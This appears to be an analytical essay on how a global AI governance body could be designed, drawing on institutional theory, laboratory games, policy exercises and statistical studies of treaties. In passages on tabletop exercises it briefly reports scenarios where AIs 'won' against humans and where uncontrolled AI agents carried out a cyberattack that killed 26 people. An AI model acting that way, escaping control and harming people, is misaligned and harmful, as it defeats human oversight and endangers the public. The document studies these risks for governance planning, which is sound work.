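When states are founding such a body, each can carry on as before if they fail to agree. A state therefore joins only if the deal is better for it than carrying on as before, or if someone pays it to join. Once the body has adopted a policy, that policy stays in place until the members agree to change it. Circumstances change and the policy may start to work badly, but any single member that still benefits can keep it going.

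Scharpf's main international example is the European Community's Common Agricultural Policy. France wanted to sell food throughout the Community, while Germany wanted to keep prices high for its own farmers. Their compromise opened the market but guaranteed prices close to German ones, and the Community had to buy what farmers could not sell at those prices. Subsidies rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting unit) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Britain and Germany paid more into the budget than they got back, but they could not impose cuts on the others. Even the limited reforms of 1984 came only after Britain threatened to leave and the policy approached bankruptcy.

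A state could be worse off in such a body than on its own, because members sometimes give up the right to act individually in the areas the body covers. If the body then fails to agree on a response to a new problem, its members may all be barred from responding on their own.

The usual way to win over objectors is to offer them side payments. Scharpf argues that this works badly when a proposal's losses are clear but its benefits are uncertain, or when the loss is something hard to value in money, such as sovereignty. Proposals to address unprecedented problems tend to have uncertain benefits, and power contests tend to involve sovereignty, so side payments may fail in the cases where a global AI body would need them most.

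But governments can escape the trap. The governments that could not reform farm policy agreed unanimously, in the Single European Act, to give up many of their vetoes. Founders can also choose a different default. If a rule expires after five years unless the members renew it, members who want a better rule gain leverage, but so do members who want no rule. Expiry dates are therefore risky for an agreement whose main purpose is to restrain its members.

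### The case for the veto

A great power that is outvoted on something it considers vital can still leave the organisation, or stay and ignore the decision. Majority rule may therefore produce more decisions that have less effect. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora argued in 1980 that the voting rules of international economic organisations have to reflect the existing distribution of power, because their decisions would otherwise be ignored.

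Suppose a majority of states wants to limit an activity, but the states opposed carry out 80% of it. If those states ignore the limit, it covers at most 20% of the activity. With a 90% chance that the limit passes, expected coverage under majority rule is at most 18%. A consensus rule would do better if it had more than an 18% chance of producing an equally strict limit that every state followed, or more than a 36% chance if consensus required a limit half as strict. Giving every state a veto can therefore lead to a better outcome even if it usually produces deadlock, but not if it also weakens the limit to almost nothing.

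The veto can also make a body possible. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, a state that fears severe harm will join only if it can block decisions, and members with this protection can safely put more important matters on the agenda. In security affairs, the veto also stops a majority from committing an organisation to a fight with a nuclear-armed member, which would be much worse than deadlock.

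At the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations in 1945, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto as fair. He calculated that equal voting would give each citizen of Iceland as much voting power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Lockwood Payton replies that by this reasoning India, Indonesia and Brazil deserved more voting rights than Britain or France. The argument from power is stronger than Romulo's because it depends only on what great powers would do without a veto, not on whether the veto is fair.

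But this argument supports a veto only for the few states whose cooperation is indispensable, not for all 193. It also depends on how much a state would lose by leaving. If a member would lose 2 from a decision and 5 from leaving, it may well comply reluctantly, which partly explains why majority voting can work in Europe. And a state that had a veto and didn't use it can still cheat afterwards, so the veto does little to solve an incentive problem.

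### Delegation and its failures

The other way to avoid deadlock is to let someone decide without asking the members each time. Buchanan and Tullock remark in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the effort of deciding mattered. In a milder version, the members of an international agency agree once on an instruction, such as inspecting all declared sites, and officials then apply it. This suits incentive problems particularly well, because a member suspected of cheating gets no vote on whether the inspectors visit.

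Members may still capture the agency. Its staff depend mostly on powerful states for money, information and political support, and can often guess what those states want. In 1999, the political scientist Strom Thacker found that how a country's votes in the UN General Assembly compared with those of the United States helped predict whether it would receive a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This is hard to explain if the IMF lends on economic grounds alone, though it doesn't prove that Washington directed individual loans. Rivals in a power contest would expect this sort of influence, so each would resist giving authority to an agency that the other might capture.

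An agency can also fail without any state interfering. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that the features that make bureaucracies effective, such as standard rules and specialised staff, can lead them to undermine their own missions. They called such behaviour pathological and described five ways it arises.

Officials may start to treat a procedure as the goal. United Nations missions in countries recovering from war have held seemingly premature elections because an election had become the sign of a successful mission. Officials may also apply one solution everywhere. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed roughly the same budget cuts and high interest rates as in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly. The IMF later admitted that these policies had made matters worse.

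Exceptions can become normal. The United Nations refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and safely, but according to many observers it relaxed this standard step by step until involuntary returns became more common. Experts with similar training may also stop noticing what outsiders see. One critic of the World Bank found that its description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to the country historians and geographers knew, but contained exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve. Different parts of an organisation can also work towards incompatible goals, as when the United Nations tried both to protect civilians in Bosnia and to remain neutral.

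Barnett and Finnemore chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are. A simpler explanation for some of them is that disagreement among member states left officials with only bad options. Still, two of the five would be especially worrying in an AI agency. Inspectors might come to tolerate small violations that nobody had punished before, and officials facing something unprecedented might apply whatever procedure they already had.

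Deadlock among members makes officials and judges harder to control, because members must agree in order to correct them. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* argues that members' failure to make political decisions has strengthened the WTO's judges more than its founders foresaw, and that this threatens the court's legitimacy.

### Between a veto for everyone and simple majority rule

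Most organisations combine elements of these approaches, and several of the combinations are quite ingenious.

Weighted votes give some members more influence than others. At the IMF, the most important decisions require 85% of the votes and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. Weighting helps mainly with power contests, because it brings the formal result closer to what powerful states would accept. It does not help when two rivals each have enough votes to block the other. The weights also have to change as power shifts. The IMF's members agreed to redistribute votes in 2010, but the US Congress did not approve the change until 2015.

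Opt-outs let a state decline an obligation without stopping others from adopting it. They can keep a nervous great power inside an organisation, and they let willing states experiment with a response to an unprecedented problem. In an incentive problem they are usually harmful, because a state that opts out benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Making the obligation take effect only once enough important states have accepted it is a partial remedy.

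Under tacit acceptance, a new rule takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The International Maritime Organization updates most technical rules on ship safety this way. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If each of 193 members objected with probability 0.05, about ten would object, far fewer than the 65 needed to exceed a third. Tacit acceptance is a good way to keep rules up to date as technology changes, which avoids part of the joint-decision trap. It is less suited to the first response to an unprecedented problem, because members have to agree on a framework before they can amend it, and it won't bind a rival that objects.

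Emergency powers allow an official to act before the members have agreed. For instance, the head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting experts. Such powers are most useful for unprecedented problems, if the founders define the trigger broadly enough to cover events they didn't foresee. But a broad trigger also makes states nervous, so they tend to limit the official to recommendations. Emergency powers could help in an incentive problem if they included immediate inspections. In a power contest, governments are unlikely to give one official much authority over the strongest states.

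With reverse consensus, a decision passes unless every member opposes it. Before 1995, the losing side in a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Under WTO rules, a ruling stands unless all members reject it, including the side that won. Requiring unanimity to reject a ruling favours enforcement, which makes reverse consensus very well suited to incentive problems. It is a poor fit for unprecedented problems, because judges need an agreed rule to apply. A powerful loser can also resist in other ways. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal court, which still needed ordinary consensus, and since December 2019 the court has had too few members to hear appeals.

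## Laboratory experiments and policy exercises

Game theorists usually assume that players calculate correctly and want only the largest payoff for themselves. When researchers pay real people to play the same games, some cooperate where a selfish player would cheat, and others turn down money that a selfish player would take. Both behaviors affect how well a committee works.

### A catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

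In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate change. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every player €15.

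Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these numbers, but they were not binding, much like the national targets governments announce at a conference. The players then contributed once, without seeing the others' contributions.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The loss was either €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the players had contributed.

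| | Both known | Loss unknown | Threshold unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided catastrophe (of 10) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average target proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Players who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 2% | 82% | 75% |

The two failures in the first column each happened because one person gave far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but the wheel landed on catastrophe for all four.

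The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is known and nine players have given 15 chips each. If the tenth also gives 15, she ends up with €32.50. If she gives nothing, she saves €6, but the group misses the threshold and she ends up with €22.75. Even if the loss were only €10, she would end up with €27.75, so she would still do better by contributing. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does little harm as long as every plausible loss is clearly worth avoiding.

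When the threshold is unknown, the group needs 200 chips to be sure of avoiding catastrophe. If all ten players give 20, each ends up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gives anything, so everyone gains from full cooperation. But if one player holds back her ten expensive chips while the others give all of theirs, the probability of catastrophe rises from zero to only 10%. That costs her €1.50 on average, plus €0.50 in lost returns on the chips, and saves her €10, so she can expect €38 instead of €30. All ten players have the same incentive, and if enough of them hold back their chips, catastrophe becomes certain.

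In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that when countries know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, the danger of crossing it enforces their agreement. Nobody has to punish a cheat, so it no longer matters that retaliation is hard to sustain in a large group. When the threshold is unknown, this enforcement disappears and countries have the usual incentive to cheat.

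A little uncertainty does much less harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction that groups succeed when the uncertainty is below a certain size and fail when it is above that size. Their results strongly supported it. With the payoffs above, that size is a range of about 16 chips, such as 142 to 158. If the range is wider, each expensive chip is so unlikely to be decisive that its buyer loses money on it.

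The players knew that every threshold between 100 and 200 was equally likely, but experts facing an unprecedented problem may not even agree on the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) tested this deeper uncertainty, called ambiguity, and found it particularly damaging. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

This is discouraging for a body that has to deal with a new danger, but it also suggests that the body could make a hopeless negotiation much easier through scientific work that narrows the uncertainty. Partial progress may achieve little, however. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that warnings helped when they located the threshold to within 10%, but not to within 30%. Even the more precise warnings did not reliably prevent catastrophe. The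 article also reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

Agreeing on a target is much less useful than learning where the danger begins. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others but contributed about half as much. If governments agree that models above a certain capability level are dangerous, they have something definite to negotiate over, but each still gains as much as before by ignoring the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing that incentive directly, through trade restrictions on countries that stay out or technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them.

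The institution in this experiment was rather weak. It had no inspectors, and with only one round, nobody could respond to cheating. A body with good verification might do much better. But the participants all accepted that the catastrophe was real and knew roughly how much damage it would do, whereas governments discussing AI don't agree on either point.

### A binding vote on a shared resource

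The main experimental evidence in favour of committees comes from *Cooperating with the future*, by Hauser, Rand and colleagues. They studied how people treat later generations, who cannot reward or punish them. In their game, also described in Harvard Gazette (2014), five online players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If the five took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, the next group got nothing. A player who took 20 therefore lost nothing, because any harm fell on later groups.

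When the players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than was sustainable. The researchers then had groups vote on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median amount (the middle of the five votes). These groups consistently preserved the pool. In a third version, voting no longer protected the pool because the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked.

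One explanation is that a majority of cooperators can restrain the others. Suppose each of five players wants to take 10 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which has a probability of 0.17. With a median vote, it survives if at least three want 10, which has a probability of 0.84. If the vote binds only three players, at least two of those three must want 10, and so must both unbound players. This has a probability of 0.38, and the pool has only about a 6% chance of lasting three generations.

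Hauser and colleagues add that voting reassures people who are willing to cooperate if others do. This may be why the real groups did better than those in the illustration, where an 84% chance of lasting each generation gives only a 59% chance of lasting three.

The vote that worked so well was a majority vote that bound the losers, which is a form of pooling. A consensus rule might have achieved nothing. In the illustration, if any player who wants 20 can block a limit and the group then returns to individual choice, the pool survives with probability 0.17, the same as with no vote. The experiment is therefore good evidence for committees that can outvote a member, but fairly weak evidence for the consensus-based kind that governments usually set up.

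That comparison is a little unfair to consensus, because a selfish player in this game has no reason to want a limit. In most incentive problems, even selfish members prefer joint restraint to a free-for-all. The ten households sharing a well would all have accepted a ban on watering gardens if it applied to everyone. A selfish player in this game is more like a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, or that somebody else will suffer from it.

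The researchers also enforced the vote perfectly, whereas states must agree to be bound, and some may refuse. A club of states that leaves out the main AI developers resembles the three bound players. If the two free players take 20 each, the other three can save the pool only by taking a total of 10. The club would have to sacrifice a great deal to offset what the outsiders do, and with a dangerous technology it might not be able to offset it at all.

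### Delay and fairness under unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock expected members to hold out for more under unanimity. A simple game shows how a sense of fairness could add to the delay. Three players have to divide a sum of money. A player chosen at random proposes a division, and the group votes on it. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the group tries again.

Suppose three selfish players are dividing 100, and the sum shrinks by 10% after each failed vote. A player who turns down an offer can expect a third of 90, or 30, in the next round. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so she offers 30 to one player and keeps 70. Under unanimity, she must offer 30 to both and keeps 40. The players settle in the first round under either rule.

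In the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish player would accept any positive amount, but many people reject low offers.

Suppose one of the two players who receive offers in the three-player game insists on an equal share. Under majority rule, the proposer can leave her out and offer 30 to the other player. Under unanimity, if the proposer offers her 30, she rejects it and the group loses 10. Unanimity should therefore lead to more equal divisions in this game, but also to more delay when a proposer misjudges what the others will accept.

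Whether the delay is worth it depends on what the excluded player can do. In this game she can only accept her loss, but a large state can ignore the decision. A more equal deal may then be better even if it takes longer, though delay does more harm in an emergency.

### Whether diplomats behave like students

Experienced negotiators might be less sensitive about fairness than students, or they might be more sensitive, because a diplomat who accepts one poor deal may invite another.

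Someone playing for her own money can also turn down a small sum on principle. A delegate has instructions from home, and if she rejects a profitable trade deal she has to explain herself to a minister, although the minister might welcome the rejection if voters resent the terms. We therefore can't infer from games played for small sums how much fairness matters when the stakes are national.

### Playing out an AI race

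In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about competition over advanced AI, players represent the United States, China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

Facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years found several recurring patterns. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Races between the players were destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and corporate and national interests were hard to align. These findings are compatible with the critics' view of committees, but they do not show how often committees succeed, and nobody randomly assigned groups to negotiate with or without one.

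The larger difficulty is that designers have to decide how AI works before anyone can play. If they assume that an unrestrained race usually ends in disaster, cooperative players will tend to do better, but the game can't be evidence for that assumption. If they give one company a secure lead, they have largely settled whether it needs anyone else's agreement. Players may learn a lot about what follows from the designers' assumptions, but they could learn the opposite from a game with different ones.

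Two runs of another tabletop exercise, on rapid AI progress, illustrate this. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the AIs won easily when China was the competent and worried government and the remaining human players behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality. China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games prove very little, but they suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on which government the designers make competent and worried.

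A person also has to play the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is by a participant who took that role and thought his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, so players had minutes for negotiations that might take real governments years.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has run several exercises with current and former officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Participants advised the US president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support.

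Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. They also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. This matters because, in the repeated game, even patient rivals cannot cooperate if cheating brings a large enough lasting lead. Given such disagreements, officials who see the same intelligence may not agree on whether they are in a power contest or facing a shared danger.

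A second report with the main title *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that began with a massive cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI acting on its own, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so their response depended on who was behind the attack. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

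This suggests that an international body could usefully help establish what happened before governments commit to incompatible responses. Its findings would have to come quickly and be credible to rivals. Participants wanted the United States to have its own capability for this, and a government that suspects China of an attack may not trust investigators China helped appoint.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with cyberattacks by criminals who had exploited a fictional government-backed AI model. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the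 developer's own account of the risks. They thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow during the crisis, and wanted frameworks that could be activated quickly.

This evidence supports the critics' view that starting a negotiation in the middle of an unprecedented crisis is a bad plan. It also supports building an institution beforehand, with agreed triggers and somebody authorised to act. The exercises did not test whether such an institution would have been fast enough, or whether governments would have accepted it in calmer times.

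In all of these exercises, participants played the American government or a European one, and nobody played a Chinese government that could accept, refuse or cheat. So the exercises can show what positions officials might bring to a negotiation, but not how often a negotiation would succeed. The designers also set the difficulty. In the second turn of the European exercises, they introduced a freely downloadable rival model with few safeguards, which removed the governments' leverage over the first developer.

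Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four cyberattack runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Repeating a scenario with more people makes the results less dependent on one unusual group, but it does not make the scenario more likely to happen or correct an assumption that all the runs share.

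## Statistical studies of organisations and treaties

Policy exercises show how officials react to an invented crisis over a few hours. Real governments have worked together in hundreds of organisations for decades. Researchers have counted these organisations' decisions and estimated what changed after states joined treaties. The results are hard to interpret because governments chose these organisations and treaties.

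### Which organisations let members outvote each other

In 2004, most intergovernmental organisations did not formally give every member a veto. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 organisations and found that 44% used majority voting, 18% used weighted voting, and 35% required unanimity or consensus.

These figures describe written rules, and many organisations that may vote, including the UN General Assembly, usually decide by consensus anyway.

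Blake and Payton also found that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity. Groups of similar states, and groups of rich states, tend to choose less demanding voting rules. So majority voting is most common where governments have the least reason to fear it. A simple comparison of voting bodies with consensus bodies would therefore be misleading.

### Whether voting produces more decisions

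Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this problem in *Decision-making in international organizations* by comparing each organisation with its own past. They sampled 30 organisations, half global and half regional, and counted the decisions that each one's main body of state delegates made from 1980 to 2011. For the United Nations, they used the Security Council.

Sommerer and colleagues measured growth in the number of decisions an organisation adopts, because raw counts would mostly reflect how much business it has rather than how well it decides. The European Union, for example, adopts several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. Their short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years. An index of 1 means no change. Both indices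 use logarithms, so that one extreme year counts for less.

They then tested whether the indices rose or fell with three features of an organisation, namely pooling, delegation and access. Access means the rights of scientists, businesses, campaign groups and other non-state participants to attend meetings, speak or occasionally vote. The table shows the predicted change when an organisation moves from the lower to the upper quartile of the sample on one feature. The 95% ranges in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

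| Feature | Change in score | Short-term index | Long-term index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.12 to 0.37 | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.21) | +0.14 (+0.02 to +0.26) |
| Delegation | 0.08 to 0.25 | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.02) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |
| Non-state access | 0.17 to 0.74 | −0.02 (−0.12 to +0.08) | +0.01 (−0.09 to +0.12) |

For a body that used to take 20 decisions a year, a long-term index of 1.14 corresponds to about 30 decisions a year. The 95% range is 21 to 44, so the benefit of pooling could be trivial or very large.

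The result for pooling holds when Sommerer and colleagues leave out the UN and the EU, or the years before the end of the Cold War. It is no longer statistically significant when they stop adjusting either for events that affected every organisation in the same year or for lasting differences between organisations. Both adjustments are sensible, so the finding's dependence on them doesn't invalidate it.

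A more serious problem is that governments often extend majority voting just when they have decided to do more together, as they did in the Single European Act. Comparing an organisation with its own past can't remove this problem, because members' willingness to cooperate also changes over time. Sommerer and colleagues adjust for how similarly members vote in the General Assembly, which probably captures only some of that change.

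Their estimates also suggest that when a consensus body introduces a little voting, as the Arab Maghreb Union did in 1991, its output tends to fall in the short term. Output tends to rise if the body already votes a lot and extends voting further, as the African Union did in 2004. The short-term effect turns positive at a pooling score of about 0.36, close to the upper quartile of the sample. These short-term estimates are only just statistically significant.

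### Why delegation seems to reduce output

Sommerer and colleagues found that organisations with more delegation tended to produce fewer decisions, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that independent officials develop their own aims, and that states then spend time supervising them.

Another explanation is that members delegate work instead of deciding each case themselves. If inspectors visit 50 sites under a standing instruction, the members may adopt no resolutions, and the organisation will score badly on both indices even though it is doing its job well.

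To test for this, Sommerer and colleagues split delegation into setting the agenda, taking the final decision and settling disputes. They found no significant effect from delegating the final decision, which they take as evidence against replacement. But they found a long-term negative effect from delegating dispute settlement, where replacement seems especially likely because members don't have to resolve a dispute if a court does it for them. We can therefore learn little from the result about whether an AI body should have a strong inspectorate.

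Non-state access had no clear effect on its own, but it did in combination with the voting rule. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of access reduced the long-term index by 0.17 in bodies with the least pooling and increased it by 0.24 in bodies with the most. The effect changes from negative to positive at a pooling score of about 0.28. One plausible reason is that outside experts help delegates find a solution, but under consensus any member can still block it. Companies hold much of the expertise on frontier AI, so an AI body would probably want them to take part. These results suggest that it would benefit more from their participation if its members could outvote each other.

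More delegation goes with higher long-term output only when the access score is above about 0.8, and most of the organisations score below that. This may be because officials with many outside partners find it easier to build support for their proposals.

These results are based on the number of decisions, which a body can increase by splitting one resolution into three. Sommerer and colleagues accept that this happens but think that growing output usually means a body is working more smoothly. Their view seems reasonable for an organisation such as the WTO, where output fell as trade negotiations stalled, but less convincing for bodies that mostly repeat the previous year's text.

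### What happened when a rivalry eased

In *Global Governance*, Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2023) examined the output of 30 organisations from 1985 to 2015. Some produced more decisions over time and others fewer, but the total stayed fairly steady, despite shifts in power between states and growing hostility to international institutions in many countries.

The Security Council changed much more than the total did. It adopted about 20 resolutions a year in the 1980s and 60 to 90 a year after 1990. The five permanent members had the same veto power in both periods, but the rivalry between them had eased. They cast up to eight vetoes a year in the 1980s and one to three a year in the following two decades.

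This is probably the best statistical evidence that power contests make committees decide less. The Council's output at least tripled when the rivalry eased, while a large increase in pooling might raise a typical body's output by half. The comparison is rough, because the Council also faced different wars in the 1990s, but it suggests that a good voting rule cannot compensate for hostile members. Rivalry did not stop the Council from deciding altogether, since it still adopted about 20 resolutions a year during the Cold War.

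Committees also seem to pay attention to the problems they were set up to address. According to Tallberg and colleagues, several studies found that the Security Council adopts more resolutions when conflicts become more severe, within the limits set by its permanent members' interests. In the African Union and three other regional organisations, the number of security decisions closely followed the number of armed conflicts involving their members. Energy decisions followed large changes in the oil price fairly closely in the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, less closely in the EU and least in the UN.

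That is evidence that these bodies respond to the outside world. But a committee that passes more resolutions about a war may not do more to end it.

### Organisations that survive without achieving much

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classified international economic organisations by how active they were. About 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which continued to operate without making progress towards their goals.

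A zombie organisation may be worse than none if governments cite it as a reason not to create a better one. But in a crisis, restarting a dormant body may be quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be active if their staff had real freedom over policy and if they could attract talented people. Causation could run both ways, since talented people avoid organisations that do nothing.

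Ranjit Lall, another political scientist, studied staff autonomy more directly in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), comparing the performance of 53 organisations using ratings that donor governments had published. Independence in practice predicted better performance, but formal independence written into an organisation's rules did not. Lall argued that officials gain this practical independence by working closely with outside groups and by doing technical work that governments find hard to monitor.

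Donor ratings are limited evidence, because officials in donor ministries may think well of an organisation that appears to run itself, whatever it achieves. Donors also mostly rate organisations that deliver aid or services, which seldom have to decide whether a powerful member has broken a promise.

Powerful members may not tolerate this sort of independence. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) model an organisation whose secretariat biases its recommendations towards what powerful states want. The more expert the secretariat, the less it does this, and the less political value a powerful state gets from its larger share of the votes. In their model, such states are willing to take part only if the secretariat's expertise stays below some limit. If this is right, the technical staff that would make an AI body useful could also give the United States or China a reason to stay out. The model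 provides no estimate of this limit.

### Whether treaties change what governments do

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. The researchers screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties. Of these, 142 reported too little data to be combined with the others. The remaining 82 provided 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

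Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect overall in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security).

This may be bad news for anyone who wants a treaty on frontier AI, depending on what "no measurable effect" means. It can mean either that many good studies found no effect or that there were too few studies to detect one. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties in these fields have either failed or not been rigorously studied.

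Researchers have studied some fields much more than others. By the mid-2010s there were about 90 quantitative studies of treaties, including roughly 35 on finance, 31 on human rights, ten on the environment, nine on trade and seven on humanitarian law. Security did not appear as a separate field. The protocol for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gives environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the fields it would compare, and also omits security. The finding about security treaties is therefore much weaker than the finding about trade.

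The method may also have favoured trade treaties. The studies measured different things, such as exports, torture and child mortality, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose a treaty reduces some harm by 2 points and the standard error is 1, so the z-statistic is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would typically halve and the z-statistic would rise to 4, even though the treaty works no better. Economists who study trade often have many thousands of observations, because they can compare each pair of countries in each year. Security researchers rarely have nearly as many, so a security treaty could have a larger effect and still get a lower score.

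Even the good result for trade is disputed. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose estimated that membership of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had done little or nothing to increase trade. Economists have since reached different answers, depending on which countries they examine and how they treat other trade agreements between the same countries.

Some treaties seemed to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman report the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

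Changes in reporting may explain some of the apparent harm from human rights treaties. Observers now look harder for abuses and count more kinds of mistreatment than they did in the 1970s, so a country can seem to get worse when only the reports have changed. The political scientist Christopher Fariss corrected for this in 2014 and found that human rights had improved over time. He also found that states that had ratified the UN convention against torture tended to have better records, the opposite of the usual result.

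### Enforcement, monitoring and size

Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Enforcement includes measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

Faster detection made cooperation much easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the other state retaliated when it detected cheating. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments usually lose little and do little about it, so they may read a damning report and carry on as before. Two military rivals have a much stronger reason to react to each other's cheating. The poor results for oversight are therefore good evidence that monitoring does little when nobody will act on it, but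 weaker evidence about inspections between rivals.

The result for enforcement could also be misleading. States that already intend to comply have little to fear from sanctions, so they may be more willing to include them. Enforcement would then be associated with good results without having caused them, and the estimate of its effect would be too high. The estimate could also be too low if states add enforcement mainly when a treaty asks for something difficult.

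Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. Their evidence is too thin in some fields to support such a broad conclusion. They also leave out that governments sometimes begin with a treaty on definitions and reporting and add penalties later.

They also report that treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, and that larger forums seemed to produce weaker results. They suggest that consensus negotiation weakens a text step by step as more countries join. That explanation fits the theory of the veto, but the effect of a forum's size is hard to separate from the effect of its subject. The UN handles most of the human rights treaties, and these might be no more effective if a small economic organisation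 negotiated them.

Effects also looked larger when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating and signing change what governments see as normal. If so, a committee can be valuable even if its text never becomes binding. But governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the committee may have done very little.

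### High compliance and shallow promises

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their international commitments most of the time. They attributed most failures to comply to ambiguous treaty text or a lack of capacity rather than deliberate cheating. On this view, a treaty body should concentrate on clarifying rules and helping members comply, and has little need for sanctions.

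Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but argued that this might be because most treaties asked for very little. They called a treaty deep if it required states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. If states mostly sign shallow treaties, compliance will be high and enforcement will seem unnecessary. But deep treaties need stronger enforcement, so high compliance with shallow ones doesn't show that states can do without enforcement when a treaty demands more.

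Judging treaties by their compliance rates can rank a treaty that changes nothing above one that reduces arms. Suppose ten states each have 100 missiles and would cut to 95 anyway to save money. A treaty with a limit of 95 gets perfect compliance but has no effect. If the limit is 50 instead, and five states comply while the other five stop at 95, compliance is only 50%, but the ten states have 725 missiles between them rather than 950.

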